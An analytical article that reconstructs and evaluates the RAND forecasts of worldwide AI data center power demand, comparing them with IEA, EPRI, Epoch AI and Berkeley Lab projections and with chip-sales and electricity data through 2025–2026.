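# How the RAND forecasts of AI power demand by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim have held up

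## What the RAND report forecast and how it reached its numbers

AI data centers house the specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. The chips and their cooling equipment need a great deal of electricity, and power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so utilities and governments want to know well ahead how much power the industry will need. In January 2025, Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim published "AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth" with RAND, a US nonprofit policy research institution. They projected that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030, and that training could require 8 GW at a single location by 2030.

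Pilz, Mahmood and Heim were writing for policymakers and worried about American competitiveness. According to the report's key findings, available in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, requests for a grid connection were taking four to seven years in regions such as Virginia, and permits were delaying both power lines and data centers. The three feared that American companies would respond by building abroad, where other countries could gain from the computing power and thieves could more easily steal advanced models. Two months later, *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*, by Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues including Pilz and Heim (2025), proposed federal measures to expand the energy supply.

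### Capacity, use and average draw

Power capacity is the most electricity a facility can draw at one moment, measured in megawatts or gigawatts (GW). Electricity use is the energy it consumes over a period, measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A data center that drew 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 TWh. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, published the white paper *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with the research group Epoch AI. The paper converts the 176 TWh that US data centers used in 2023 into an average draw of about 20 GW.

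Those data centers had much more than 20 GW of capacity, because few facilities run at full capacity all the time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) gives a central estimate of about 40 GW for US capacity. Epoch AI heard from experts that data centers draw 40% to 50% of their rated capacity on average, and from Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, that its data center customers draw 60%. The gap looks similar worldwide. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the industry, puts total consumption at about 45 GW, roughly half of the 88 GW that the RAND report gives for global data center capacity in 2022.

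The RAND forecasts are for power capacity, so comparing them with statistics on electricity use requires an assumption about average load. At full load all year, 327 GW of capacity would use about 2,860 TWh; at half load, it would use about 1,430 TWh. AI facilities probably average more than half load because their chips cost too much to leave idle, and EPRI assumes 70% in one of its calculations.

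### The total forecast

The forecasts of 68 GW for 2027 and 327 GW for 2030 cover all AI data centers worldwide. For 2025 alone, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim expected AI data centers to need about 10 GW of additional capacity, more than Utah's total power capacity. In its newsletter of February 11, 2025, RAND described the 2027 figure as "almost a doubling of global data center power requirements in 2022". This makes sense if the 68 GW for AI is added to the 88 GW that all data centers required in 2022. The 2030 forecast for AI alone is nearly four times that 2022 total.

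The forecasts assume that the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim estimated how much power those chips would need and treated finding it as a separate problem for policymakers to solve. The 327 GW figure is therefore closer to an estimate of how much power the industry might want than of how much data center capacity it will manage to open. If the world ends 2030 with much less capacity, the reason could be that factories made fewer chips or that there wasn't enough power to run them, and these two explanations would reflect very differently on the forecast.

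### The single-site forecast

The other projection concerns training, the long computation that produces an AI model. One site might need up to 1 GW for training by 2028 and up to 8 GW by 2030, the output of about eight nuclear reactors, "if current training compute scaling trends persist". Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into one model, and Epoch AI found it growing about fourfold a year. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim noted that decentralized training algorithms could spread the load over several locations, though the power would still have to be supplied.

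A rise from 1 GW to 8 GW in two years means that power multiplies by about 2.8 each year. Power would grow at almost the same rate if compute quadrupled each year while chips delivered about 40% more computation per watt each year, the rate of improvement that EPRI uses (4 divided by 1.4 is 2.9). This match suggests that the RAND figures include little increase in the length of training runs, since longer runs would spread the same energy over more days and require less power. However, this is an inference from two rounded endpoints.

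Epoch AI had made a more detailed calculation of the same kind a few months earlier. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster needed 27 MW. Epoch projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. It also assumed that chips would be four times as efficient, that lower-precision arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power requirement by a factor of 24, to about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or 6 GW. Without the longer runs, the estimate would be three times as high, so 8 GW is not an extreme reading of the trend.

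### From chips to gigawatts

The total forecast starts with the power capacity of the AI chips already in place and adds the power that each later year's chips will need. It does not depend on the size of any training run.

Pilz, Mahmood and Heim put the AI capacity in place at the beginning of 2025 at 10.7 GW, according to EPRI. EPRI's white paper also contains a rough check on this number. By mid-2024, Nvidia and Google had supplied chips with the computing power of about 4 million H100s, which comes to 6 GW at 1,500 watts each. Total computing power was doubling every 10 months, and extending that trend to the start of 2025 gives about 9 GW. This somewhat overstates the growth in power, because chips are becoming more efficient. Using the 64% yearly growth in power that EPRI derives elsewhere in the paper, the result is nearer 8 GW. But the count leaves out other suppliers and sales before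 2022, so 10.7 GW is plausible and perhaps a little high.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. With processors, networking, cooling and power distribution losses included, Epoch AI estimates 1,700 watts per chip and EPRI about 1,500. At those rates, the 10 GW that the RAND report forecast for 2025 would power between 5.9 and 6.7 million H100s. EPRI reaches a similar amount of power by starting from spending. The $371 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to spend on AI data centers in 2025 could pay for around 5 million of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which would need 10 GW at close to 2,000 watts each. EPRI adds that data centers open some time after the money is spent, so not all the chips bought in 2025 would be drawing power by December.

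According to EPRI, the RAND report assumed that chip output would grow by 70% a year, the middle case in a range of 30% to 100% from Epoch AI's 2024 work. Epoch AI based the range on the two parts of manufacturing that were then limiting supply: advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, and high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 at the end of 2024, and planned further growth of 60% a year through 2026. High-bandwidth memory was almost sold out until 2026. SK Hynix, the leading producer, expected demand for it to rise by 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected production volume to rise by 45%.

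Epoch AI also looked at chip companies' own forecasts. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year, and AMD expected 70% for data center chips. Part of that growth would come from higher prices, so Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips would grow by about 35% and 60% a year. Both figures are below the 70% that RAND adopted for its middle case. The firmest evidence for the middle case, TSMC's packaging plan, extended only to 2026, four years before the forecast ends.

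Wafer supply could also limit growth late in the decade. The 2 million H100s that analysts expected for 2024 would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production line, so wafers were not scarce then. But growth of 70% a year for six years multiplies chip output by 24, while Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer production to grow by only 5% to 20% a year. By a crude extrapolation that keeps the number of chips per wafer constant, AI would need between 40% and 90% of such a line by 2030. Epoch AI thought it plausible that AI chips would come to dominate TSMC's best lines, but did not include that in its main projection.

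### A reconstruction of the totals

The following calculation is an approximate reconstruction of the forecast from these figures, not RAND's own worksheet. It starts with 10.7 GW, adds 10 GW in 2025, and makes each later year's addition 70% larger than the one before (17 GW in 2026, 28.9 GW in 2027, and so on). The total after *n* years is 10.7 + 10 × (1 + 1.7 + … + 1.7ⁿ⁻¹). The table also shows the totals with growth at either end of Epoch AI's range.

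| End of year | Added that year at 70% growth (GW) | Total at 70% (GW) | Total at 30% (GW) | Total at 100% (GW) | Published RAND total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.0 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 | about 21 |
| 2026 | 17.0 | 37.7 | 33.7 | 40.7 | |
| 2027 | 28.9 | 66.6 | 50.6 | 80.7 | 68 |
| 2028 | 49.1 | 115.7 | 72.6 | 160.7 | |
| 2029 | 83.5 | 199.3 | 101.1 | 320.7 | |
| 2030 | 142.0 | 341.2 | 138.3 | 640.7 | 327 |

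The reconstruction is 2% below the published total for 2027 and 4% above the one for 2030. This is close enough to suggest that the structure is right, even if the report used different rounding or a varying growth rate. The published figure of about 21 GW for 2025 comes from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey that cites the RAND report and was produced by ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology. This figure supports reading each total as applying to the end of the year, since 10.7 GW plus 10 GW is 20.7 GW. The 2030 figure also supports that reading, because the reconstruction gives about 199 GW for the start of 2030, far short of the published 327 GW.

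The 70% growth rate applies to each year's additions, not to the whole stock. If the stock grew by 70% a year from 10.7 GW, it would reach only 53 GW at the end of 2027 and 258 GW at the end of 2030, and neither number matches what RAND published. EPRI seems to have applied the rate to the stock, because its table attributes the 70% to RAND but lists 140 GW for 2030, which is what 10 GW becomes after five years of 70% growth.

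ITU reports that AI data center demand rose from 0.4 GW in 2020 to 4.3 GW in 2023. It attributes these figures to the United States but compares them with the 21 GW total. They may well be world figures, since Epoch AI cites the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for 3 GW of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023. If so, the world added about 6.4 GW in 2024, and adding 10 GW in 2025 would be a 56% increase over that, so the first step of the forecast was not extreme.

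### How much depends on the growth rate

The total for 2030 falls from 341 GW to 138 GW if the growth rate is 30% instead of 70%, and rises to 641 GW if it is 100%. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim took their rate from a range that includes both 30% and 100%, so the same source would also have supported a forecast less than half as large as their 327 GW, or nearly twice as large. The rates that Epoch AI derived from the company forecasts, 35% and 60%, give totals of about 155 GW and 274 GW.

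The size of the first addition matters almost as much. Each gigawatt added in 2025 adds 33 GW to the total by the end of 2030, because all the later additions are multiples of the first. Starting with 7.5 GW instead of 10 would have made the reconstructed total about 259 GW. The starting stock matters far less. If operators scrapped every chip in place at the beginning of 2025, the total for 2030 would drop by only 3%.

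The reconstruction holds power per chip constant, so 70% more chips means 70% more power. Newer chips draw more power, however. A B200 needs about a third more than EPRI's figure for an H100. Epoch AI's growth rate is for pieces of silicon of a fixed size, so it would already include some of this increase if the newer chip simply contains more silicon. Better efficiency lowers the total only if it makes buyers want fewer chips, because a chip that does twice the work with the same watts still adds the same amount of power. In the single-site forecast, which starts from a quantity of computation, the same improvement would halve the power required.

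Because the additions compound, two thirds of the capacity in the reconstruction arrives in 2029 and 2030. The total should be about 38 GW at the end of 2026, compared with 34 GW on the path for 30% growth and 41 GW on the path for 100% growth. That 7 GW gap is no larger than the uncertainty in any estimate of the world's AI capacity, but it grows to 30 GW by the end of 2027.

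## How the 2030 total compares with other forecasts

RAND's 327 GW is far above what other forecasters expect for 2030. The most comparable forecast is from EPRI and Epoch AI, who projected in August 2025 that AI capacity would exceed 100 GW worldwide and 50 GW in the United States. Most other forecasts are for the electricity use of all data centers, including those that do no AI work, so they need some conversion before they can be compared with RAND's.

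The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast in April 2025 that the world's data centers would use 945 TWh in 2030. In the Base Case of the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, the electricity use of AI servers grows by 30% a year. In April 2026 the IEA raised its total slightly, to 950 TWh. Its annual World Energy Outlook, published that November, put the figure at roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario that follows governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

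Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds, forecast in December 2024 that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The lab's update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), extends the forecast to 2030, with a central estimate of 649 TWh and a range of 521 to 843 TWh. EPRI forecast in 2024 that data centers would use 4.6% to 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, and in 2026 it raised the range to between 9% and 17%.

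| Publisher and date | Region | Covers | Unit | Method | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2025 | World | AI only | GW | Extrapolates chip supply | 327 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | World | AI only | GW | Extrapolates computing power, chip output and spending | over 100 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | US | AI only | GW | Takes half of the world figure | over 50 |
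| IEA, April 2025 | World | All data centers | TWh | Base Case, with AI server use growing 30% a year | 945 |
| IEA, April 2026 | World | All data centers | TWh | Central projection, updated for bottlenecks | 950 |
| IEA, November 2026 | World | All data centers | TWh | Stated Policies Scenario | about 1,000 |
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | US | All data centers | TWh | Equipment model | 325 to 580 (for 2028) |
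| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | US | All data centers | TWh | Equipment model | 649 (521 to 843) |
| EPRI, 2024 | US | All data centers | % of US electricity | Growth scenarios, up to 15% a year | 4.6 to 9.1 |
| EPRI, 2026 | US | All data centers | % of US electricity | Count of projects | 9 to 17 |

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

RAND's 327 GW would use about 1,430 TWh a year at 50% utilization and about 2,010 TWh at 70%. The IEA originally forecast 945 TWh for all data centers, so AI alone would use 1.5 to 2.1 times as much under RAND's forecast. The IEA says its 950 TWh is around 3% of the world's electricity demand in 2030. At the same ratio, RAND's AI data centers would use 4.5% to 6.3%.

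A different assumption about utilization can't reconcile these numbers. Even if AI used all 1,000 TWh in the latest IEA forecast, 327 GW of capacity would have to run at an average of only 35%. AI's share must be well below that. The IEA projected in April 2026 that electricity use in AI-focused data centers would triple between 2025 and 2030, while the total for all data centers would rise by 465 TWh. If AI-focused data centers accounted for all of that increase, they would use about 700 TWh in 2030, and utilization would have to be 24%, which is implausibly low for such expensive chips. The 100 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI projected is much easier to reconcile with the IEA forecast, since it would use about 440 TWh at 50% utilization and 610 TWh at 70%.

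The RAND and IEA forecasts differ mainly in their growth rates. The IEA's tripling in five years is equivalent to 25% a year. RAND's total rises from about 21 GW at the end of 2025 to 327 GW at the end of 2030, nearly a sixteenfold increase, or 73% a year.

*Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the November Outlook forecasts 120 GW of new data center capacity by the end of the decade, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. The figure is secondhand, but it fits the IEA's forecast that data center electricity use will rise by about 515 TWh. New capacity of 120 GW would use that much at 49% utilization, which is normal for the industry. The AI share would be somewhat over 90 GW. RAND's totals imply about 306 GW of new AI capacity over the same five years, more than three times as much.

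The IEA has considered steeper growth and thinks it has become less likely. In its April 2026 report, it notes that capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and is expected to rise by another 75% in 2026. But it also describes tighter bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing, including a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last at least until the end of 2027. Memory was one of the two components from which Epoch AI derived the growth range that RAND used. The IEA sees room for a higher path after 2030, once investment has relieved the bottlenecks, but that would be too late for RAND's forecast.

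The American forecasts are closer to RAND's. EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that half of the world's AI capacity would be in the United States. If so, RAND's 327 GW worldwide would mean about 164 GW there, which would use 720 TWh a year at half load and about 1,000 TWh at 70%. The lower figure is 10% above Berkeley Lab's central estimate and within its range, although Berkeley Lab's estimate also covers all the data centers that do no AI work.

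The IEA's forecast is hard to reconcile with Berkeley's. EPRI cites an IEA estimate that the United States accounted for 45% of the world's data center electricity use. If that share still held in 2030, Berkeley's forecast of 649 TWh for the United States would imply about 1,440 TWh worldwide, far above the 1,000 TWh in the Outlook. Both forecasts can be right only if the American share rises to about two thirds. That is conceivable, because most of the leading AI companies are American, but it would be a large shift in a few years. The IEA's figure may therefore be low, and the gap between it and RAND's forecast is not a reliable measure of RAND's error.

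### Why the same growth rate gives 140 GW and 327 GW

EPRI and Epoch AI used several methods to reach their forecast of "over 100 GW". One uses the same growth rate as RAND, 70% a year, but gives 140 GW in 2030, less than half of RAND's total.

One estimate of 142 GW for 2030 starts with 10 GW in 2025 and grows the whole installed stock by 70% a year for five years (10 × 1.7⁵ = 142). The reconstruction of RAND's forecast instead grows the yearly additions by 70% and covers six years, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2030.

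Most of the gap comes from the sixth year, 2030. A note to another of EPRI's estimates indicates that EPRI's calculation stops at the end of 2029, when the reconstruction is at 199 GW, 57 GW above EPRI's total. The reconstruction then adds another 142 GW during 2030, as much as EPRI's entire total.

About 10 GW of the 57 GW difference comes from EPRI's rounding of the starting stock, and the rest comes from growth in the first year. A stock of 10.7 GW growing by 70% gains 7.5 GW in a year, while RAND expected 10 GW of additions in 2025. Additions then grow by 70% a year in both calculations, so the initial 2.5 GW gap between them grows at the same rate. The choice between the methods is therefore a choice of figure for new capacity in 2025. RAND stayed closer to the source of the rate, because Epoch AI had estimated growth in chip production, which determines additions, rather than growth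 in the stock.

Besides their estimate based on 70% growth, EPRI and Epoch AI calculated 120 GW from the recent trend in installed computing power, which implies 64% growth in power a year, and 100 GW from 40% annual growth in spending. For the spending estimate, they added up each year's new capacity, whereas for the others they compounded total capacity. The accompanying note starts from a baseline of 10 GW, adds 14 GW of new capacity in 2025, and has additions grow by 40% a year through 2029. Taken literally, those steps give 163 GW, not the 100 GW in the table. The same steps at 70% would give about 330 GW, almost exactly RAND's total. Because the white paper's results depend so much on the method of calculation, its lower figures are weak evidence against RAND's.

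Their lowest estimate, 60 GW worldwide in 2030, already looks out of date. It used a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that AI investment would grow 5% a year, from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. The IEA expects spending of about $700 billion in 2026 alone. That figure covers all capital spending by the companies included, and higher memory prices will absorb part of it without adding capacity, but 5% annual growth is no longer a realistic lower case for the next few years.

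### What each method leaves out

RAND's type of extrapolation needs only a starting point and a growth rate, so it leaves out anything that could change the rate, such as a memory shortage, a fall in investors' confidence or a lack of customers. EPRI and Epoch AI acknowledge this limitation in their own projections, which they call "not robust evidence about future growth", especially late in the decade, because the projections require investment to keep growing quickly.

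For Berkeley Lab's model, Smith and colleagues started with the servers and AI chips that manufacturers had shipped or were expected to ship, based on information available through November 2025. They estimated how many AI chips would be operating in any year by assuming that each stays in service for five years. For each type of server, they estimated average power from its rated maximum, its idle power and how heavily it is used. In the central case for 2030, servers that train models run at 80% of their computing capability and servers that answer users' requests run at 20%. Finally, they added the power used by storage, networking and cooling.

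Because the model has separate parts, Smith and colleagues could vary them one at a time:

| Change to the central case | US data center use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| None | 649 |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 |
| Servers answering requests run at 30% instead of 20%, with higher idle power | 782 |

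The last change has the largest effect, and it has no equivalent in RAND's forecast. Busier servers use more electricity over the year, but they need the same capacity at full load. A forecast in gigawatts therefore avoids this uncertainty, but it is less useful for estimating how much fuel power plants will burn. Chip lifetimes also matter less to RAND's total, because nearly all of its 2030 capacity would be less than five years old.

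Smith and colleagues say they did not model changes in supply chains, market conditions, regulation or the availability of grid power. Their forecast is therefore no more constrained by electricity supply than RAND's. It is lower because they expect fewer chips, or expect the chips to draw less power on average.

The lab's revisions suggest its method is fairly stable. Its estimate for 2024 is now 192 TWh, at the low end of the range in the earlier report, partly because manufacturers shipped fewer AI chips in 2023 and 2024 than the lab's data had shown. But the new central estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is near the middle of the old range.

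EPRI's 2026 forecast instead counts data center projects. This shows where the load will appear, which utilities need to know and a chip forecast can't show. But it misses sites that nobody has proposed yet, which matter more the further ahead the forecast goes. It can also overestimate demand. The IEA warns that some projects in the pipeline won't go ahead, and that data centers often request larger grid connections than they need at first and fill up with servers gradually.

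If Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is 11.8% of American electricity use in 2030, then EPRI's 9% to 17% is roughly 500 to 940 TWh. That range includes both Berkeley's central estimate and the 720 TWh that RAND's total implies at half load and a 50% American share. Both are above EPRI's 2024 range. In two years, the bottom of EPRI's range rose to about where the top had been. According to the 2025 white paper, the earlier forecast came out before much of the evidence on how fast customers were adopting AI and how much companies were investing in it.

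### Reception and criticism

Other organizations soon used RAND's figures. EPRI and Epoch AI cited its estimate of 10.7 GW for the start of 2025 when they chose a starting figure for their own report. ITU repeated the totals in its survey of AI governance, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has also drawn on the projections. These citations don't independently confirm the forecast. The EPRI and Epoch AI report uses the same 70% growth rate as RAND, but this isn't independent confirmation either, because both reports took the rate from Epoch AI's 2024 work.

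Critics have mostly addressed steep forecasts in general. Koomey and Schmidt (2025), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, responded to headlines about "explosive" growth in electricity demand and argued for relying on empirical data. Koomey had studied an earlier scare, around 2000, when some commentators predicted that the internet would consume an enormous share of American electricity. Instead, electricity use by the world's data centers grew by about 56% between 2005 and 2010 and by very little in the years after that. Operators learned to run several workloads on one server, so they needed fewer servers, and they greatly reduced the energy used for cooling.

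Koomey's precedent is a good reason to distrust any forecast of six years of exponential growth, but the same savings are not available again. In large AI data centers, cooling and other building loads now add only 10% to 30% to the computing equipment's power use, according to EPRI, so even eliminating them would not offset one year of growth at 70%. More efficient chips may not reduce demand either. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but electricity use in AI-focused data centers still rose by 50% in 2025, as people used AI more and for more demanding tasks. The precedent would repeat only if companies decided that they had enough chips.

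London Economics International, a consulting firm, raised a different objection in 2025. It calculated that the data center growth forecast by American utilities and grid operators would take about 90% of the world's new chip supply through 2030, although the United States accounts for less than half of world chip demand. This is a strong argument against adding up utilities' forecasts, because developers often approach several utilities about a single project. It is a weaker argument against RAND's forecast, which starts from chip supply and can't exceed it. The firm's ceiling would also rise if chip production grew by 70% a year, so its disagreement with RAND is about how many chips factories will make.

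The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) notes that a forecast that is too high can lead to overinvestment that customers pay for, while one that is too low increases the risk of blackouts. A utility that read 327 GW as the expected outcome could overinvest.

Pilz, Mahmood and Heim presented the 327 GW total as conditional. As TweakTown reported at the time, it applies "if exponential growth in AI chip supply continues", so lower capacity would not by itself mean the forecast had failed. The condition can still be criticized as unlikely. The IEA's bottlenecks and London Economics' ceiling both concern chip supply, and RAND's choice of 70% growth as its middle case implied that actual growth was about as likely to be higher as lower. If 40% is more realistic, the same method gives about 175 GW.

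## The total forecast against chip sales and electricity data

The end of 2025 is the first date with enough evidence to check the total forecast. RAND's figures imply that AI data centers worldwide would need about 21 GW by then. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by that date would take about 30 GW, roughly New York State's peak demand. The forecast seems to have been too low in its first year, although up to two thirds of the gap may come from different assumptions about the power each chip needs.

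### From chip sales to 30 GW

Epoch AI estimated how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold each quarter since the start of 2022. It multiplied sales of each chip model by its rated power, the most the chip can draw under sustained load. It then multiplied the sum by 2.5 to get facility power, which also includes servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The chips alone account for about 12 GW, in line with the figure of over 10 GW in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

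The multiplier comes from a data center that uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 finding that chips account for about 40% of the power in an AI data center, which matches the multiplier.

Chip numbers are harder to establish, because most companies don't publish unit sales. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI divided revenue from AI computing by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell chip draws more power than a Hopper chip, using Huang's figures would raise the estimate of total power slightly.

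Most of the individual estimates have a 90% confidence interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 on either side, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If every estimate were too high by that much, the total would be 20 GW, but errors for different chips should partly cancel. The count also includes chips since retired, but this has little effect because chips sold before 2024 make up only about 12% of the total.

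### How much of the gap is real

A multiplier of 2.5 gives 1,750 watts for an H100. That is close to the 1,700 watts Epoch AI used in 2024 but well above EPRI's 1,500, which implies a multiplier of about 2.1. In the documentation for its sales data, Epoch AI says a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. The table below applies each multiplier to the 12 GW of chips sold by the end of 2025 and to the about 5.2 GW sold by the end of 2024, summed from Epoch AI's quarterly data.

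| Basis | End of 2024 (GW) | End of 2025 (GW) | Added in 2025 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip power times 2 | 10 | 24 | 14 |
| Chip power times 2.1 | 11 | 26 | 15 |
| Chip power times 2.5 | 13 | 30 | 17 |
| RAND | 10.7 | about 21 | 10 |

A multiplier of 2 probably gives the fairest comparison, because the chip count then nearly matches RAND's starting stock. On that basis, AI capacity at the end of 2025 was about 3 GW higher than RAND's figures imply, since the chips sold that year needed 14 GW rather than RAND's 10 GW. With a multiplier of 2.5, they needed 17 GW, so RAND underestimated the 2025 additions with either multiplier.

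Some of the extra power went to chips that each draw more, as Blackwell models largely replaced the H100 during the year. This part of the gap is real too, because those chips need more capacity, but it means the number of chips sold grew more slowly than their total power demand.

Installation delays can't explain the gap, because RAND's forecast started from chip supply and Epoch AI also counts chips once they are ready to install, even if no data center has connected them yet. The use of rated power doesn't explain it either, because both figures are for maximum load. Delays do affect how much capacity was running. At a multiplier of 2.5, the total grew 2.3-fold during 2025, so about 24 GW was in service at the end of the year if chips take three months to install, or about 20 GW if they take six.

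OpenAI's disclosures give separate evidence on growth. The company reported about 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's capacity grew faster than the world total but was only about 6% of the 30 GW. The explorer also estimates the computing power that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. If the other four needed as much electricity per unit of computing as OpenAI, the five together had about 7 GW of capacity. Most of the 30 GW must therefore power chips used by cloud customers, Chinese companies and other parts of Google and Meta, for which there is less information.

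In August 2025, S&P Global reported a much lower number, saying that AI power demand was "currently estimated at 5 GW" and citing EPRI and Epoch AI. This is half of the 10 GW that EPRI and Epoch AI's white paper used as its worldwide starting point, so it describes the United States at about the beginning of 2025 and doesn't conflict with a worldwide total of 30 GW in December.

### What the electricity data show

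According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50%, while global electricity demand grew by only 3%. The 485 TWh total equals an average draw of about 55 GW.

The two growth rates imply an upper limit on electricity use by AI-focused data centers. Total use by all data centers rose by about 70 TWh. If AI-focused data centers accounted for all of that increase, and their use grew by 50%, they used 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025, or an average of 24 GW in 2025. If use by other data centers also grew, the AI-focused total was lower. With 5% growth elsewhere, it would be about 166 TWh in 2025, or 19 GW on average, and with 10% growth, about 109 TWh, or 12 GW.

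These averages are consistent with 30 GW of capacity in December. Capacity was only about 13 GW in January, and with steady exponential growth it averaged 20 GW over the year. A three-month installation delay lowers the average to between 16 and 17 GW. At 70% utilization, the installed chips would draw a little under 12 GW, or about 100 TWh over the year.

Applying the same steps to RAND's path from 10.7 to 21 GW gives about 80 TWh. The 20 TWh difference is much smaller than the uncertainty about AI's share of the IEA total, so the electricity data can't show which capacity figure is right.

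The IEA's growth rate is harder to reconcile with either figure. Average AI capacity nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025 on Epoch AI's numbers and more than doubled on RAND's path, but the IEA's figure for electricity use rose by only half. Many new chips may have been uninstalled for lack of a building or running at low load, or the IEA's category may include a lot of older equipment whose electricity use grows slowly. The IEA also uses satellites to track the most advanced sites, which it calls "AI factories". Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, so it at least doubled each year, which is much closer to the chip data.

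Berkeley Lab's revised US estimate for 2024, 192 TWh, is 4.7% of the country's electricity. According to Smith and colleagues, the revision reflects both the lower chip shipments and new assumptions about servers that answer users' requests. The earlier report assumed that these servers ran at an average of 40% of their computing capability. Industry experts told the lab that companies install enough servers for their busiest hours, so many do little at other times. The new model uses the much lower rates of ordinary corporate data centers, which reach 20% in 2030.

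In the model, idle servers draw 20% of their rated power. A server that works 20% of the time, at full rated power, therefore averages 36% of its rating, while a training server that works 80% of the time averages 84%. Some experts thought idle power could be as high as 50%, which would raise the first average to 60%, but a hardware architect at a major chipmaker supported the 20% figure. Annual electricity use is therefore a poor guide to installed capacity, even with an accurate count of the chips.

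In the same model, US data center electricity use grows by 22% in 2025, to about 234 TWh, and by 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. The acceleration fits the RAND forecast, but it is partly a projection, because the lab's main shipment data end in the third quarter of 2025.

### How much growth the forecast still needs

Capacity would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to reach RAND's 68 GW by the end of 2027. It would then have to grow about 1.7-fold a year to reach 327 GW by the end of 2030. Starting from RAND's own 21 GW, capacity would have had to grow 1.8-fold a year to reach 68 GW.

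The first stage of the forecast looks easy because it requires adding 38 GW in two years, or 19 GW a year, slightly more than the 17 GW that Epoch AI's count implies for 2025. The second stage requires adding 259 GW in three years, or 86 GW a year, about five times the 2025 rate.

More capacity was added in 2025 than RAND expected, so annual additions can grow more slowly than 70% a year and still bring the total to 327 GW in 2030. Starting from 17 GW in 2025, they need to grow by about 45% a year, or about 55% with the lower multiplier of 2. The total would reach about 230 GW if additions grew by 30% a year, the bottom of the range from which RAND took its rate, and 115 GW if they stayed at 17 GW a year.

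There is less evidence for 2026. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI's worldwide power draw in mid-2026 at "tens of gigawatts", which is too vague to test the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and that energy efficiency improves by about 40% a year. Together these imply that power grew about 2.4-fold a year, faster than in RAND's forecast. One more year at that rate would bring the total to about 70 GW at the end of 2026, a year earlier than RAND forecast.

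Construction forecasts give some support for rapid growth in 2026. In *US Grid Constraints*, written for SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect American data centers of all kinds to add 21 GW during the year and yearly additions to reach 84 GW by 2030. In the reconstruction of RAND's forecast, AI adds 17 GW worldwide in 2026. If AI accounts for most of the American construction, additions are again ahead of RAND's forecast.

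In April 2026, the IEA described a memory shortage and limits on advanced chip manufacturing, including packaging. Both reduce chip supply, so a long shortage would break the condition on which RAND's forecast depends. Demand could still reach 68 GW by 2027, because additions have to grow by only about 8% a year to get there. But if memory stays scarce through the end of 2027, as the IEA expects, chipmakers will have three years to raise output to the level that 327 GW requires.

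Grid connections and gas turbines limit how many chips can run. Orders for turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation will always be faster than waiting for the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, however, found that companies such as Bloom Energy and Wärtsilä had supplied alternatives to the scarce large turbines, and that getting around the shortage was "far easier than many had feared". Ostrovsky adds that electricity is cheap compared with the hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

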